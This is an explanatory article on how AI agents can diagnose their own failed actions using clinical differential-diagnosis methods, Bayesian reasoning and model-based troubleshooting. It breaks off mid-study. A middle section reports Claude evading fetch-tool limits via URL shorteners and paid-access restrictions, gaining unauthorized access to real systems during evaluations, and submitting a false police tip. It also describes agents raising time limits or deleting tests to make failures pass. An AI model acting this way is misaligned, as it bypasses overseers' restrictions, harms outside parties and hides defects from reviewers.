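# Teaching AI agents to form differential diagnoses of their own failures

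## What is a differential diagnosis, and why would an agent need one?

A differential diagnosis is a list of the possible causes of a problem, ranked by probability and revised as evidence comes in. Physicians work this way because many illnesses share the same symptoms. Chest pain can come from the heart, the lungs, the stomach or a strained muscle, and the right treatment for one of these can be useless or harmful for another. AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, have a similar problem because their actions often fail and the error message may fit several causes. An agent that accepts the first plausible explanation may repair the wrong thing.

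### Agents, trajectories and failed actions

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results. The model itself only produces text, so developers let it act by building a scaffold of prompts, programs and extra model calls around it. The scaffold leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. It takes a command from the model's text, runs it in a tool such as a command line or a web browser, and returns the result. The model then produces its next step.

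An agent's trajectory is the record of these steps, tool calls and results in one run. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that resolving one issue in a software project often takes more than 40 steps.

An action fails when its result is not what the task needed. Some failures produce an error message, and others leave no sign in the agent's own account of what it did. An engineering article by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes this account from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

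A coding agent might edit a program and then run its tests, which check whether the code still behaves as intended. If the run does not finish within the time limit, the system stops it and returns a timeout message. The message would be the same whether the edit introduced a loop that never ends, the server that runs the tests was slow that day, or one of the tests was faulty, for instance because it waits for a reply that no program sends. The cause could also be something that nobody has thought of yet.

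Developers who debug agents face this ambiguity all the time. Huo and colleagues point out that a failure may come from a genuine defect, chance (language models choose their words partly at random), a condition of the environment, or some mixture of these.

### The steps of a diagnosis

Medical schools teach diagnosis as a sequence of steps, though the number varies. An online course at the University of Maryland has seven, starting with acquiring data and representing the problem accurately, and ending with reprioritizing the list of hypotheses and testing the new leading one. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a National Academies report by a US expert committee, describes a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis, and repeat until they judge that they know enough. Either version applies fairly easily to the timeout.

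| Step | In the clinic | After the timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the problem | Take the history, examine the patient, state the complaint precisely | Note which test was running, what output came before the stop, and what has changed since the last good run |
| List causes | Write down the illnesses that fit the findings | Write down the edit, the server, the test, and a place for causes not yet thought of |
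| Rank them | Put the likeliest illness first | Consider how common each cause is and how well it fits the output |
| Include the dangerous ones | Keep a grave illness on the list even if it is unlikely | Consider whether the edited program is, say, writing endlessly to a shared database |
| Choose a test | Order the examination whose result could change the treatment | Run the old version of the program on the same server |
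| Revise | Reorder the list in light of the result | Do the same |
| Decide when to stop | Treat once more certainty would not improve the decision | Make the repair, or hand over with the remaining causes named |

The agent describes the failure before listing possible causes so that it doesn't assume one of them. If it starts with "the program is stuck in a loop" instead of the observation "the tests time out", it has already made a diagnosis and skipped the list.

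Ranking by probability alone would also neglect causes that are unlikely but dangerous. McDonough's *Clinical Reasoning*, a chapter of a University of Washington textbook, puts both the most likely and the most lethal causes on the prioritized list, and has the clinician look for findings against each illness as well as for it. A checklist for clinicians from UPMC, a hospital system in Pittsburgh, has a line for the "must-not-miss" diagnosis. In software, a runaway write to a shared database may be far less likely than a slow server, but an agent that overlooks it and reruns the tests will repeat the damage.

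According to the same checklist, a clinician should know before ordering a test what specific question it answers and whether the answer would affect the diagnosis or the patient's care. Agents can easily gather information that fails this standard. Rereading the whole program after a timeout, for example, produces plenty of text but little information about the server. Running the old version on the same server is more useful, since a slow server should delay both versions, while an endless loop in the edit should keep only the new one from finishing.

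When one or two candidates remain, clinicians verify the leading diagnosis by checking whether it accounts for the signs, whether it fits what they know of the patient, and whether a single diagnosis is appropriate. This last check is easy to forget with software. The server may be slow and the edit may also have slowed the program, and neither alone would have caused a timeout.

According to the National Academies committee, clinicians do not need to be certain of a diagnosis before they treat a patient. They need to reduce their uncertainty enough to choose well, and the patient's response to treatment can refine the diagnosis. Similarly, an agent that undoes its edit may fix the problem and also gains evidence about the cause. If the edit is easy to undo, the agent can reasonably undo it before investigating fully, provided it does not later report a guess as a finding.

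### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Each possible cause of the timeout calls for a different response. If the edit created an endless loop, the agent should correct or undo the edit. If the server is slow, the code needs no change, and the agent should wait and run the tests again. If the test is faulty, someone with the authority to change it should fix it, and that may not be the agent. If the true cause is not on the list yet, the agent needs more information before it repairs anything.

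Suppose a test timed out because the server was slow, but the agent blames its edit. It rewrites correct code and reruns the tests, which pass because the server has recovered. The pass looks like confirmation, so every later step builds on a false lesson and an unnecessary change. The reverse mistake can do more harm. If the edit has made the program very slow, an agent that blames the server may raise the time limit until the tests pass, and users then get the slow program. An agent that blames the test may delete it, which removes the warning along with the timeout.

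An agent's mistaken diagnosis can also mislead the person who reads its report. A reviewer who reads that the agent fixed an endless loop will look at the loop and have no reason to look at the server, so the next engineer's tests time out too. If the agent instead blames a slow server and clears its own edit, the reviewer may approve a defective edit. Reports about causes are harder to check than reports about outcomes. One database query shows whether a flight reservation exists, whereas checking a stated cause means repeating part of the investigation. This is a good reason for the report to name the causes that the agent did not rule out. The National Academies committee similarly wants clinicians to share the working diagnosis with patients, explain how uncertain it is, and tell them each time it changes.

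### When the agent's own action may be the cause

When an agent investigates its own failed action, the possible causes include its own earlier work. Physicians don't face this with a new patient, but they do when a health problem arises during treatment. For an agent it is the usual case. The model that wrote an edit also judges it, usually with the same text in front of it. Huo and colleagues describe an agent that misunderstands the user's instruction at its first step and builds on the misunderstanding, undetected, until it falls into an infinite loop. When that agent looks for the cause of the loop, its misreading appears in the trajectory as though it were part of the task.

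An agent has a fuller record to work from than most physicians get. The trajectory contains every command and result, while a patient may forget when the pain began. But the relevant line is hard to find. A long task can fill more than a hundred thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), most of which have no bearing on the failure. Huo and colleagues also note that a wrong decision at step 7 may not become visible until step 50.

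The larger advantage is that the agent can often repeat the run. It can restore the old version of the program, run the same tests on the same server, then put the edit back and run them again. A physician cannot go back a week and withhold a drug from the same patient. But a single rerun can mislead, because a test may pass in one run and fail in the next even when nobody has changed the system.

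Some actions also have effects that a rerun can't undo. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. An agent therefore has to decide whether a rerun is safe before using one as a test, and the dangerous explanations on its list are directly relevant to that decision.

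### Reflection after a failed attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an influential early method for learning from failure, requires much less of the agent than a differential diagnosis, only a single free-form reflection after each failed attempt. An Actor, the agent proper, attempts the task, and an Evaluator scores the trajectory. If the attempt fails, a Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory and score, then writes a short text about what went wrong and what to do instead. The scaffold stores these texts, usually keeping one to three, and gives them to the Actor for the next attempt. The model's weights do not change.

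This worked well on the tasks of the time. In AlfWorld, a set of text-based simulated households, the agent did tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer. The scaffold triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or had taken more than 30 actions. The agent with reflection completed 130 of 134 tasks and kept improving over 12 rounds of attempts, while an agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a written reflection added 8 percentage points beyond the gain from giving the model its most recent trajectory to read.

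These comparisons set reflection against no reflection, so they don't show whether considering several candidate causes would have worked better than considering one. The household tasks also suited single explanations. A common failure there was that the agent acted as though it held an object it had never picked up, and one careful reading of the trajectory can reveal that mistake. But after the timeout, the trajectory may be equally consistent with a fault in the edit, the server or the test, and the Reflexion loop doesn't require a second candidate or a check to tell the two apart. Shinn and colleagues counted the reliance on the model's self-evaluation as a disadvantage, but expected it to shrink as models improved.

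Mistakes also did little harm in the experiments, because the scaffold reset the household before each new attempt. A wrong explanation wasted another try and perhaps, because the text was stored, misdirected a few later ones. A company's live database isn't reset between attempts.

Reflect-and-retry is still used. Huo and colleagues call it the foundational mechanism for correcting an agent within a task and include it among the recovery strategies in their checklist for organizations. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version in which an evaluator scores every action, a score of zero triggers a new written plan, and the memory holds at most three plans.

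### Agents that met a restriction

Obstacles outside the laboratory can be harder to interpret than a timeout, because some of them are deliberate. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. In other cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal. It calls most of the behavior in the report "persistence", which it defines, as quoted in Fortune, to mean that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

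When a fetch fails, the address may contain a typo, in which case the agent should correct it. The website may be down, and the agent should wait. The tool may have a technical quirk, and the agent should find another route. Or someone may have set a limit on purpose, and the agent should stop and ask. Trying a shortened address makes sense only if the limit is a quirk. But doing so doesn't prove that the model misdiagnosed the failure, because a model that recognized the limit as a rule and evaded it could have sent the same address. Listing more possible causes would help a model that mistook the rule for a glitch, but it would do little for one that had recognized the rule.

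Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. If a model in that position sees signs of a live system, either the simulation is realistic or the instructions are wrong. A realistic simulation may well be the more likely explanation, since the instructions support it. The model should still include mistaken instructions as a must-not-miss diagnosis, because if it wrongly dismisses them, it may break into a stranger's computers. If the scaffold lets the model contact the people running the evaluation, asking them is a much safer test than trying the attack.

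## How are competing causes weighed, and which test should come next?

Suppose an agent hits a timeout and suspects its own edit, a slow server or a faulty test. It has to decide how likely each explanation is and what to check first. Probability theory gives a method for both decisions, and this example is small enough to work by hand.

### Priors, likelihoods and odds

The prior probability of a cause is the probability the agent gives it before seeing new evidence. Suppose the agent starts with 0.5 for its own edit (it has just changed the program), 0.3 for a slow server, 0.1 for a faulty test and 0.1 for something else. It then undoes the edit and reruns the tests.

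The likelihood of a cause is the probability of the observed result if that cause is the true one. If the edit caused the timeout, undoing the edit should remove it, so the probability that the timeout persists is only 0.05, which allows for the chance that the agent did not undo the edit completely. A slow server or a faulty test would usually produce a second timeout, say with probability 0.9, but the server may recover between runs and a faulty test sometimes passes. The agent has very little basis for estimating the likelihood of "something else", so it uses 0.5.

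Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides each product by the total, so the results add up to 1. If the timeout persists, the products are 0.025, 0.27, 0.09 and 0.05, and their total is 0.435. The probability that the slow server is the cause is therefore 0.27 / 0.435, or about 0.62.

| Cause | Prior | Probability that the timeout persists | Posterior if it persists | Posterior if it disappears |
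|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own edit | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Slow server | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Faulty test | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Something else | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

When only two causes matter, the odds form of the rule is quicker:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of the edit being the cause rather than the server start at 5 to 3. A second timeout has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.9, or 1 to 18, so the odds become 5 to 54 and the server is about 11 times as probable as the edit. If the timeout disappears, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.1, and the edit becomes about 16 times as probable as the server.

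Evidence discriminates between two causes when it is more probable under one than the other, so the likelihood ratio differs from 1. The same result can discriminate between one pair of causes but not another. Here the odds of the server against the faulty test stay at 3 to 1 whether or not a second timeout occurs, because both causes make it equally probable. To separate them, the agent could run the old version on a different server. If a timeout there has probability 0.1 when the first server was the problem and 0.9 when the test is faulty, seeing one would change the odds from 3 to 1 for the server to 3 to 1 for the test.

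Multiplying the likelihood ratios from repeated runs of a test is valid only if the runs are independent given the cause. If the agent failed to undo the edit completely, every rerun will time out for the same reason, and ten reruns are hardly better evidence than one for ruling out the edit as the cause.

### The information in a test

To compare tests before running them, the agent needs a measure of its uncertainty about the cause. The usual one is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the causes. It is 0 bits when one cause is certain and 1 bit when two causes each have probability 1/2.

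The agent in the example starts with 1.69 bits of uncertainty. If it undoes the edit, it will have 1.49 bits left if the timeout persists and 0.85 if the timeout disappears. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two outcomes (0.435 and 0.565) gives an average of 1.13 bits, so the expected information gain of the test is about 0.56 bits. No test with two possible outcomes can yield more than 1 bit on average. If the timeout persists, the agent's uncertainty barely falls, but it still learns something important because the leading cause changes from the edit to the server.

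Suppose the agent instead rereads the log line recording that the system stopped the run at the time limit. That line was certain to appear under every cause on the list, so every likelihood ratio is 1, the probabilities stay the same and the expected gain is zero. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proved a counterpart in pure logic, that a measurement contradicting none of the current diagnoses leaves the set unchanged.

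De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, built this measure into the General Diagnostic Engine, a program for troubleshooting circuits. At each stage, the program computes the expected entropy after every possible measurement and recommends the measurement with the lowest expected entropy. It looks only one step ahead because evaluating whole sequences of measurements would take too much computation.

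Recent systems apply the same idea with language models. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes BED-LLM, which selects the question with the largest expected information gain, and MedClarify, which chooses follow-up questions for a patient in the same way. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) presents ACTMED. Before anyone performs a clinical test, ACTMED uses a language model to simulate the possible results and estimates how far each would shift the diagnosis. It then weighs the expected information against the test's cost. With this approach, nobody has to collect a table of likelihoods in advance, but any mistake in the simulated results carries over into the choice of test. For example, a model that underestimates how often servers are slow may
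undervalue a test for slow servers.

Agents left to choose their own tests don't reliably pick discriminating ones. McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, had 12 language models diagnose a simulated espresso machine with nine possible faults. In each turn, the agent named a fault and chose an action, such as descaling the machine, and a sensor to read. According to another language model that judged the choices, in roughly half of all turns the agents picked actions that would confirm their current hypothesis, and these actions were generally not strategic.

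In this task, an agent can find the fault much sooner just by not retrying causes it has ruled out. Guessing at random among nine faults takes nine turns on average, but only five if the guesser never repeats a wrong answer. Two of the smaller models, Nemotron 12B and Nemotron 30B, averaged about 5.2 and 6.8 turns, so they did no better than random guessing without repeats, which uses no sensor readings. When McCabe and colleagues added a list of the faults already tried and those remaining to the prompt, the three Nemotron models ran out of turns in fewer than 8% of episodes and found the faults significantly sooner. At least part of their trouble was therefore in keeping track of what they had tried, which a scaffold can do for them.

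### Tests and repairs that cost something

De Kleer and Williams assumed that every measurement takes the same effort. For an agent, reading a server's load may take a minute, while getting a colleague to repair a test may take an hour. Information gain also doesn't measure whether a result would change what the agent does. Testing whether the server is short of memory or disk speed reduces uncertainty, but the result is of little use if the agent can only wait in either case.

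Decision-theoretic troubleshooting (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1995) looks for the sequence of observations and repairs with the lowest expected cost. Its simplest result is a rule that orders repairs by the probability of each cause divided by the cost of its repair, highest first. According to *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011), this kind of greedy procedure is optimal when repairs are the only actions and exactly one component is broken. The derivation below also assumes that each repair is certain to fix its component, that its cost doesn't depend on the order, and that the agent can see after each repair whether the problem is gone.

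Consider two neighboring repairs, A and B, in any sequence. Let R be the probability that the problem is still there when the agent reaches them. If it does A first, it pays A's cost with probability R, and B's cost only if A did not solve the problem:

A first: R × c(A) + (R − p(A)) × c(B)

B first: R × c(B) + (R − p(B)) × c(A)

Everything else in the sequence costs the same either way. Subtracting one line from the other shows that A should go first whenever p(A) × c(B) > p(B) × c(A), or equivalently, p(A) / c(A) > p(B) / c(B). If any two neighbors are in the wrong order, swapping them saves money, so the cheapest sequence runs from the highest ratio to the lowest.

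For the timeout, "something else" can be set aside for now because it has no repair. The edit, the server and the test then have probabilities of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. If rewriting the edit takes 40 minutes, waiting for the server takes 10, and having the test repaired takes 60, the server has the highest ratio of probability to repair time. The agent should therefore wait for the server first, even though the edit is the more probable cause. This takes 43 minutes on average, against 51 if the agent starts by rewriting the edit.

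To decide whether to make an observation, the troubleshooter compares the expected time for the best repair-only plan with the expected time for making one observation and then repairing, and chooses the shorter. It repeats the comparison after each observation. Suppose a one-minute reading of the server's load settles whether the server is slow. If it is slow, the agent waits 10 minutes. Otherwise the agent rewrites the edit and, if that fails, has the test repaired. The average time falls to about 38 minutes, including the reading. The reading would be worth making if it took less than 6.7 minutes, the average time it saves by sparing the agent a wait when the server is healthy.

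An agent that undoes its edit is attempting a repair and also gathering evidence about the cause. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 1996), a follow-up paper, extended the method to repairs that also serve as evidence, and to configuration changes made only to see what happens. The extended method has to represent persistence, meaning which conditions stay the same from before an action to after it. Persistence fails, for example, if a server recovers on its own while the agent is undoing its edit.

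The ordering rule can also go wrong when delay does harm, such as when a program is writing uncontrollably to a shared database. The harm from waiting then depends on which cause is true, so the derivation no longer holds. The agent should stop the program before working through the list of possible causes.

### Several faults at once

The ordering rule and the table of posteriors both assume that only one cause is present. Real systems can have two faults at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. Five components, each either working or broken, give 32 possibilities. Reiter, and independently de Kleer and Williams, found a way to handle these combinations without listing them all, by reasoning from a description of how the system should behave.

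Their shared example is a small circuit. Three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, each receive 2 and 3, so each should output 6. The adder A1 sums the outputs of M1 and M2, and the adder A2 sums those of M2 and M3, so both should output 12. In fact, A1 outputs 10 and A2 outputs 12.

A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. The first conflict set here is M1, M2 and A1. If all three worked, A1 would output 12, but it did not, so at least one of them is broken.

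The second conflict comes from the output that looks right. If M1 and A1 work, M1 outputs 6, so M2 must have output 4 to make a total of 10. If M3 and A2 also worked, A2 would output 4 + 6 = 10, but it outputs 12. So M1, A1, M3 and A2 cannot all be working either.

Any diagnosis has to include at least one component from each conflict set. A set that does so is a hitting set, and it is minimal if removing any component would make it miss a conflict. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets, if a diagnosis is defined as a smallest set of broken components consistent with the observations. In the circuit there are four:

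- A1 alone
- M1 alone
- M2 and A2 together
- M2 and M3 together

M2 cannot be the only broken part, because its wrong output would have made both sums wrong. It can be broken only if a second fault cancels the error in A2's output.

The theory is still in use, and *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) states it in nearly the same terms. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that its first published algorithm, Reiter's procedure for computing the sets, could miss some diagnoses, and they published a corrected version. Larger systems remain difficult because the number of diagnoses can grow exponentially with the number of components, as Siddiqi and Huang note.

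Probabilities then rank the candidates. De Kleer and Williams gave each component a 1% chance of being broken, independently of the others. After the two outputs are observed, the probability that only A1 is broken is 0.478, and the probability that only M1 is broken is the same. The best next measurement is M1's output, which should be 6 if A1 is the broken part and 4 if M1 is. The measurement gives 6, which raises the probability for A1 to 0.942.

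Many troubleshooters would stop at a probability of 0.942 and replace A1. In this example, the next measurement shows that M2 is outputting 4, which explains A1's total of 10 without any fault in A1. After one more measurement, the leading diagnosis is that M2 and A2 are both faulty, with a probability of 0.970. The case was deliberately unusual because the two faults cancelled each other. A diagnosis with a probability of 0.942 should be wrong about once in 17 times, and the program had calculated that measuring M2 would probably reveal little. Stopping at 0.942 might still be sensible if the replacement is cheap and easy to reverse.

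Reiter also showed why crossing items off a list of diagnoses can fail. Suppose someone measures M2's output right after the first two readings and finds 5. Two of the four diagnoses require an output of 6 and the other two require 4, so the measurement rules out all four. Four new diagnoses replace them, each with three broken components. An agent that has refuted every cause on its list should therefore consider combinations of causes, as well as causes it has not yet thought of.

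The same reasoning works for software. Suppose the old version of the program times out on the usual server, so either the server or the test is at fault. The edited version also times out on a second server known to be fast, so either the edit or the test is at fault. The minimal hitting sets are the test alone, or the edit and the server together. The double fault can be more probable than the single one. If edits and servers are each faulty 30% of the time, tests are faulty 5% of the time, and these faults are independent, the double fault is about 3.5 times as probable as the faulty test alone.

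The circuit method makes assumptions that agents often violate. De Kleer and Williams excluded components that fail only some of the time and assumed that a measurement never disturbs the device. Later work relaxes some of these restrictions. *Spectrum-Based Sequential Diagnosis*, by Gonzalez-Sanchez, Abreu and colleagues, describes a debugging method that picks software tests one at a time to narrow down the candidates and allows for several faults, including intermittent ones. *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults*, by Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu, extends model-based diagnosis to faults that arise when components interact.

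Failures that require two causes together are easy to misdiagnose. If a timeout happens only when the server is slow and an edit has slowed the program, undoing the edit removes the timeout, and so does moving to a faster server. An agent that tries only one of these fixes will blame the cause it changed and rule out the other.

### When the true cause is not on the list

Reiter's theory requires a predetermined list of the components that might fail. He acknowledged that it therefore could not handle bridge faults, which are unintended connections between parts of a circuit. A list of probable causes has the same weakness. If the probabilities of the named causes add up to 1, no evidence can raise the probability that all of them are wrong above zero.

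The entry for "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis, leaves room for that conclusion. Suppose the timeout persisted after the agent undid its edit, and the agent then runs an empty test, with the old program, on a different server. That times out too. The agent gives this result a probability of 0.02 under each named cause and again uses 0.5 for "something else". The probability of the catch-all rises from 0.11 to 0.76, so the agent should look for new explanations, perhaps a time limit set to zero. Without the catch-all, the slow server would have a probability of 0.70 both before and after the test, because the result was equally unlikely under every cause on the list.

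The 0.5 assumed for the catch-all is hard to justify. The statisticians Leonard Savage and George Barnard argued about this problem in a discussion published in 1962, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints. Savage held that anyone can complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else", although the probability of the data under that entry will be vague. Barnard replied by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Nobody can say, because the entry doesn't describe a mechanism. In the empty-test example, changing that result's probability under the catch-all from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the catch-all's own probability from 0.76 to 0.39, and changing it to 0.9 raises the catch-all to 0.85.

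The prior probability of an unlisted cause is also hard to set. Savage expected it to be very small in most cases, and thought the approach workable as long as a person could believe this in good faith. That belief may be reasonable for a well-understood instrument, but an agent working in an unfamiliar company's systems has less reason to hold it. Records of how often past investigations ended with an unlisted cause would be a better guide than intuition, because people tend to underestimate what a list leaves out.

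Dennis Lindley, another statistician in the discussion, was content to treat all the probabilities as conditional on the hypotheses that someone had suggested. If someone suggested a good new one, he would add it. Barnard objected that probabilities conditional on different lists are not comparable. I think this matters for an agent's report, because "62% slow server" means less if the agent considered only two other causes than if it considered ten.

 

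*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) shows how to compute the odds between named hypotheses without specifying a prior or likelihood for the catch-all, since the unknown terms cancel. In the timeout example, the server is about 11 times as probable a cause as the edit after a second timeout, whatever the agent assumes about "something else". When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, it takes its probability from the catch-all, and the odds among the old hypotheses don't change.

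But odds alone can be badly misleading, as their own example shows. A food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella, and all five are positive. She had assumed that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one, so the result favors carelessness by 3.2 million to 1. Yet even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes out of five only about once in 3,000 visits. The inspector then considers whether her test strips were contaminated, which would have made every result positive. The likelihood ratio favors contamination over a careless kitchen by 3,125 to 1, and she can calculate this without testing more dishes. An agent that thinks of a new cause late can also check it against earlier results, because they are still in its trajectory.

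## Why do clinicians settle on a diagnosis too early?

Physicians learn to consider alternatives, but they still often miss the correct diagnosis. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed the records of 347 patients from general medical wards in five Swiss hospitals. They defined a diagnostic error as a missed opportunity to reach a correct diagnosis in time, and found errors in 52 patients (15%). Of these patients, 43 came to harm. Most had something like a longer stay, a temporary illness or an extra procedure, but five suffered major harm, a category that includes death and permanent disability.

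In 40 of the 52 cases, clinicians considered the correct diagnosis too late or not at all. In 26, they gave too much weight to a competing diagnosis. They also often ordered tests late or neglected findings from the physical examination. The average error had almost seven contributing factors.

The figure of 15% depends partly on judgment. The two reviewers agreed on an error in only 18 patients before discussing the cases. Marx and colleagues mention that researchers using similar methods at a US hospital found 7%, and suggest that their own broader definition explains part of the gap.

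In one of the Swiss cases, a patient arrived with a fever, a fast pulse and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The team diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and started antibiotics. A blood test then suggested a clot, but the patient was allergic to iodine, so the team could not do the usual scan to rule out a clot in the lungs. When the patient's blood pressure fell during the night, they suspected a clot was the cause. The patient actually had necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that destroys the tissue under the skin, and needed emergency surgery the next morning.

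The team may have had two diagnoses that seemed sufficient and interpreted each new sign to fit them. Or nobody on duty may have known that blood-filled blisters, together with pain far worse than the skin would suggest, point to a deeper infection. Researchers have argued for two decades about whether faulty reasoning or missing knowledge explains more diagnostic errors. The answer matters for agents too, because a procedure for considering alternatives addresses only faulty reasoning.

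### Fast and slow thinking

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) is a major source for the claim that clinicians often settle on a diagnosis too early. It analyzed 100 errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved injury, and 33 patients died. Faulty systems, such as poor communication between teams, contributed to 65 errors, and faulty thinking contributed to 74. The most common single cause was settling on a diagnosis too early, known as premature closure, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

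All 100 cases were errors, so the sample left out cases in which a clinician settled on a diagnosis early and was right. The study therefore shows that premature closure accompanies many errors, but not how often stopping early leads to one.

The usual explanation for premature closure draws on dual-process theory, a psychological model of two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and largely automatic, matching the present situation to similar ones in memory. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and works through a problem in steps. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a patient with obesity, poorly controlled diabetes and a warm, red, painful leg. These signs fit the familiar pattern of cellulitis, a skin infection, so System 1 produces that diagnosis almost at once. A careful history might reveal recent surgery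 and a long time in bed, in which case the clinician should also consider a blood clot in the leg.

System 1 relies on heuristics, mental shortcuts that save effort and usually work. When a shortcut leads to a systematic error, psychologists call the error a cognitive bias. Examples include anchoring and availability bias, in which a clinician judges a diagnosis too likely because it comes easily to mind, perhaps after seeing a similar patient that week. According to Hartigan and colleagues, researchers have described more than 100 such biases, nearly 40 of them in medicine.

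The physicians Pat Croskerry and Mark Graber are leading advocates of the view that these biases cause a large share of diagnostic errors. They accept that clinicians need knowledge, but think that most errors come from defects in reasoning. They believe a clinician can learn to notice situations that tend to produce bias and use System 2 reasoning to override the first impression. This is difficult, because the clinician has to know the common biases, detect one while it is operating, decide to intervene and apply a suitable correction, without becoming too hesitant to decide.

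System 2 reasoning also leads to mistakes. A physician who deliberates may give up a sound judgment to agree with a senior colleague, or may reason correctly from probabilities and still miss a rare disease that resembles a common one. Hartigan and colleagues note that experience makes System 1 more accurate, but that experienced physicians also tend to commit to a diagnosis earlier.

### Missing knowledge

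Geoffrey Norman of McMaster University, and Henk Schmidt and Silvia Mamede of Erasmus University Rotterdam, put much more weight on what clinicians know. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue that errors arise in both fast and slow thinking because the clinician lacks access to the right knowledge. In their view, the speed of thinking depends on the kind of knowledge a person retrieves. Remembered patients come to mind quickly, while formal rules take longer to apply.

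Much of the disagreement is about how System 1 and System 2 relate. *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two views. In the "check-and-balance" view, System 2 checks System 1. In the other, the systems work together and depend on the same knowledge. If the second view is correct, telling clinicians to slow down will help only if thinking more slowly lets them recall something useful.

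This account has to explain why Graber and colleagues found so few gaps in knowledge, only about 3% by one later count. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) reply in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* that a review of records can show what went wrong in a physician's reasoning but usually not why. In one of Graber's 100 cases, a physician took a patient's high white cell count as a sign of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when the count was stable and came from a bone marrow disorder. The reviewers classified the error as overestimating the usefulness of a finding. But a physician who didn't know that the disorder could cause a high count would have made the same mistake, and the record would probably look the same.

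### Judging an error after the fact

Another problem is that reviewers who look for biases in past cases usually know how the case ended. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues gave 37 physicians eight written cases and asked which biases from a list were present in each. The ending implied a correct diagnosis in half of the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong.

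They also could not agree on which biases they were seeing. Their agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zwaan and colleagues had recruited them from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, an organization devoted to reducing diagnostic errors, so they were not novices.

The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so some disagreement was likely. Reviewers may do better with coarser questions, such as whether the correct diagnosis appears anywhere in the notes before a certain date. Marx and colleagues asked questions more like this and read each record in chronological order to limit the effect of hindsight. Still, the result weakens any count of specific biases by reviewers who already knew the cases were errors, including the count that made premature closure the leading cause. People who label the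 mistakes in an agent's failed trajectories will probably face the same difficulty.

### An experiment with a distracting clue

Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight because researchers decide in advance which participants will see a misleading clue. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used this approach to look for premature closure directly. Mamede was also on the team, so the experiment comes from researchers who favor the knowledge account.

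The study aimed to distinguish two ways a misleading clue might cause an error. If the clue makes people settle on a diagnosis and neglect the rest of the case, they should read faster. If it sets up a conflict between two diagnoses, they should take longer.

The participants were 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates who had not yet begun clinical training. Each diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. Four cases had a distractor (a striking finding that suggests the wrong disease) at the beginning, four had one at the end and four had none. The researchers varied which cases appeared in which version, so that no student saw the same case twice.

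One case describes a 45-year-old lawyer with pain in the upper abdomen. He drinks heavily, his liver feels irregular, and he has small spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. The case also includes a distractor: he had surgery for prostate cancer five years ago and has had no recent checks. The researchers counted a diagnosis of "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error due to this distractor.

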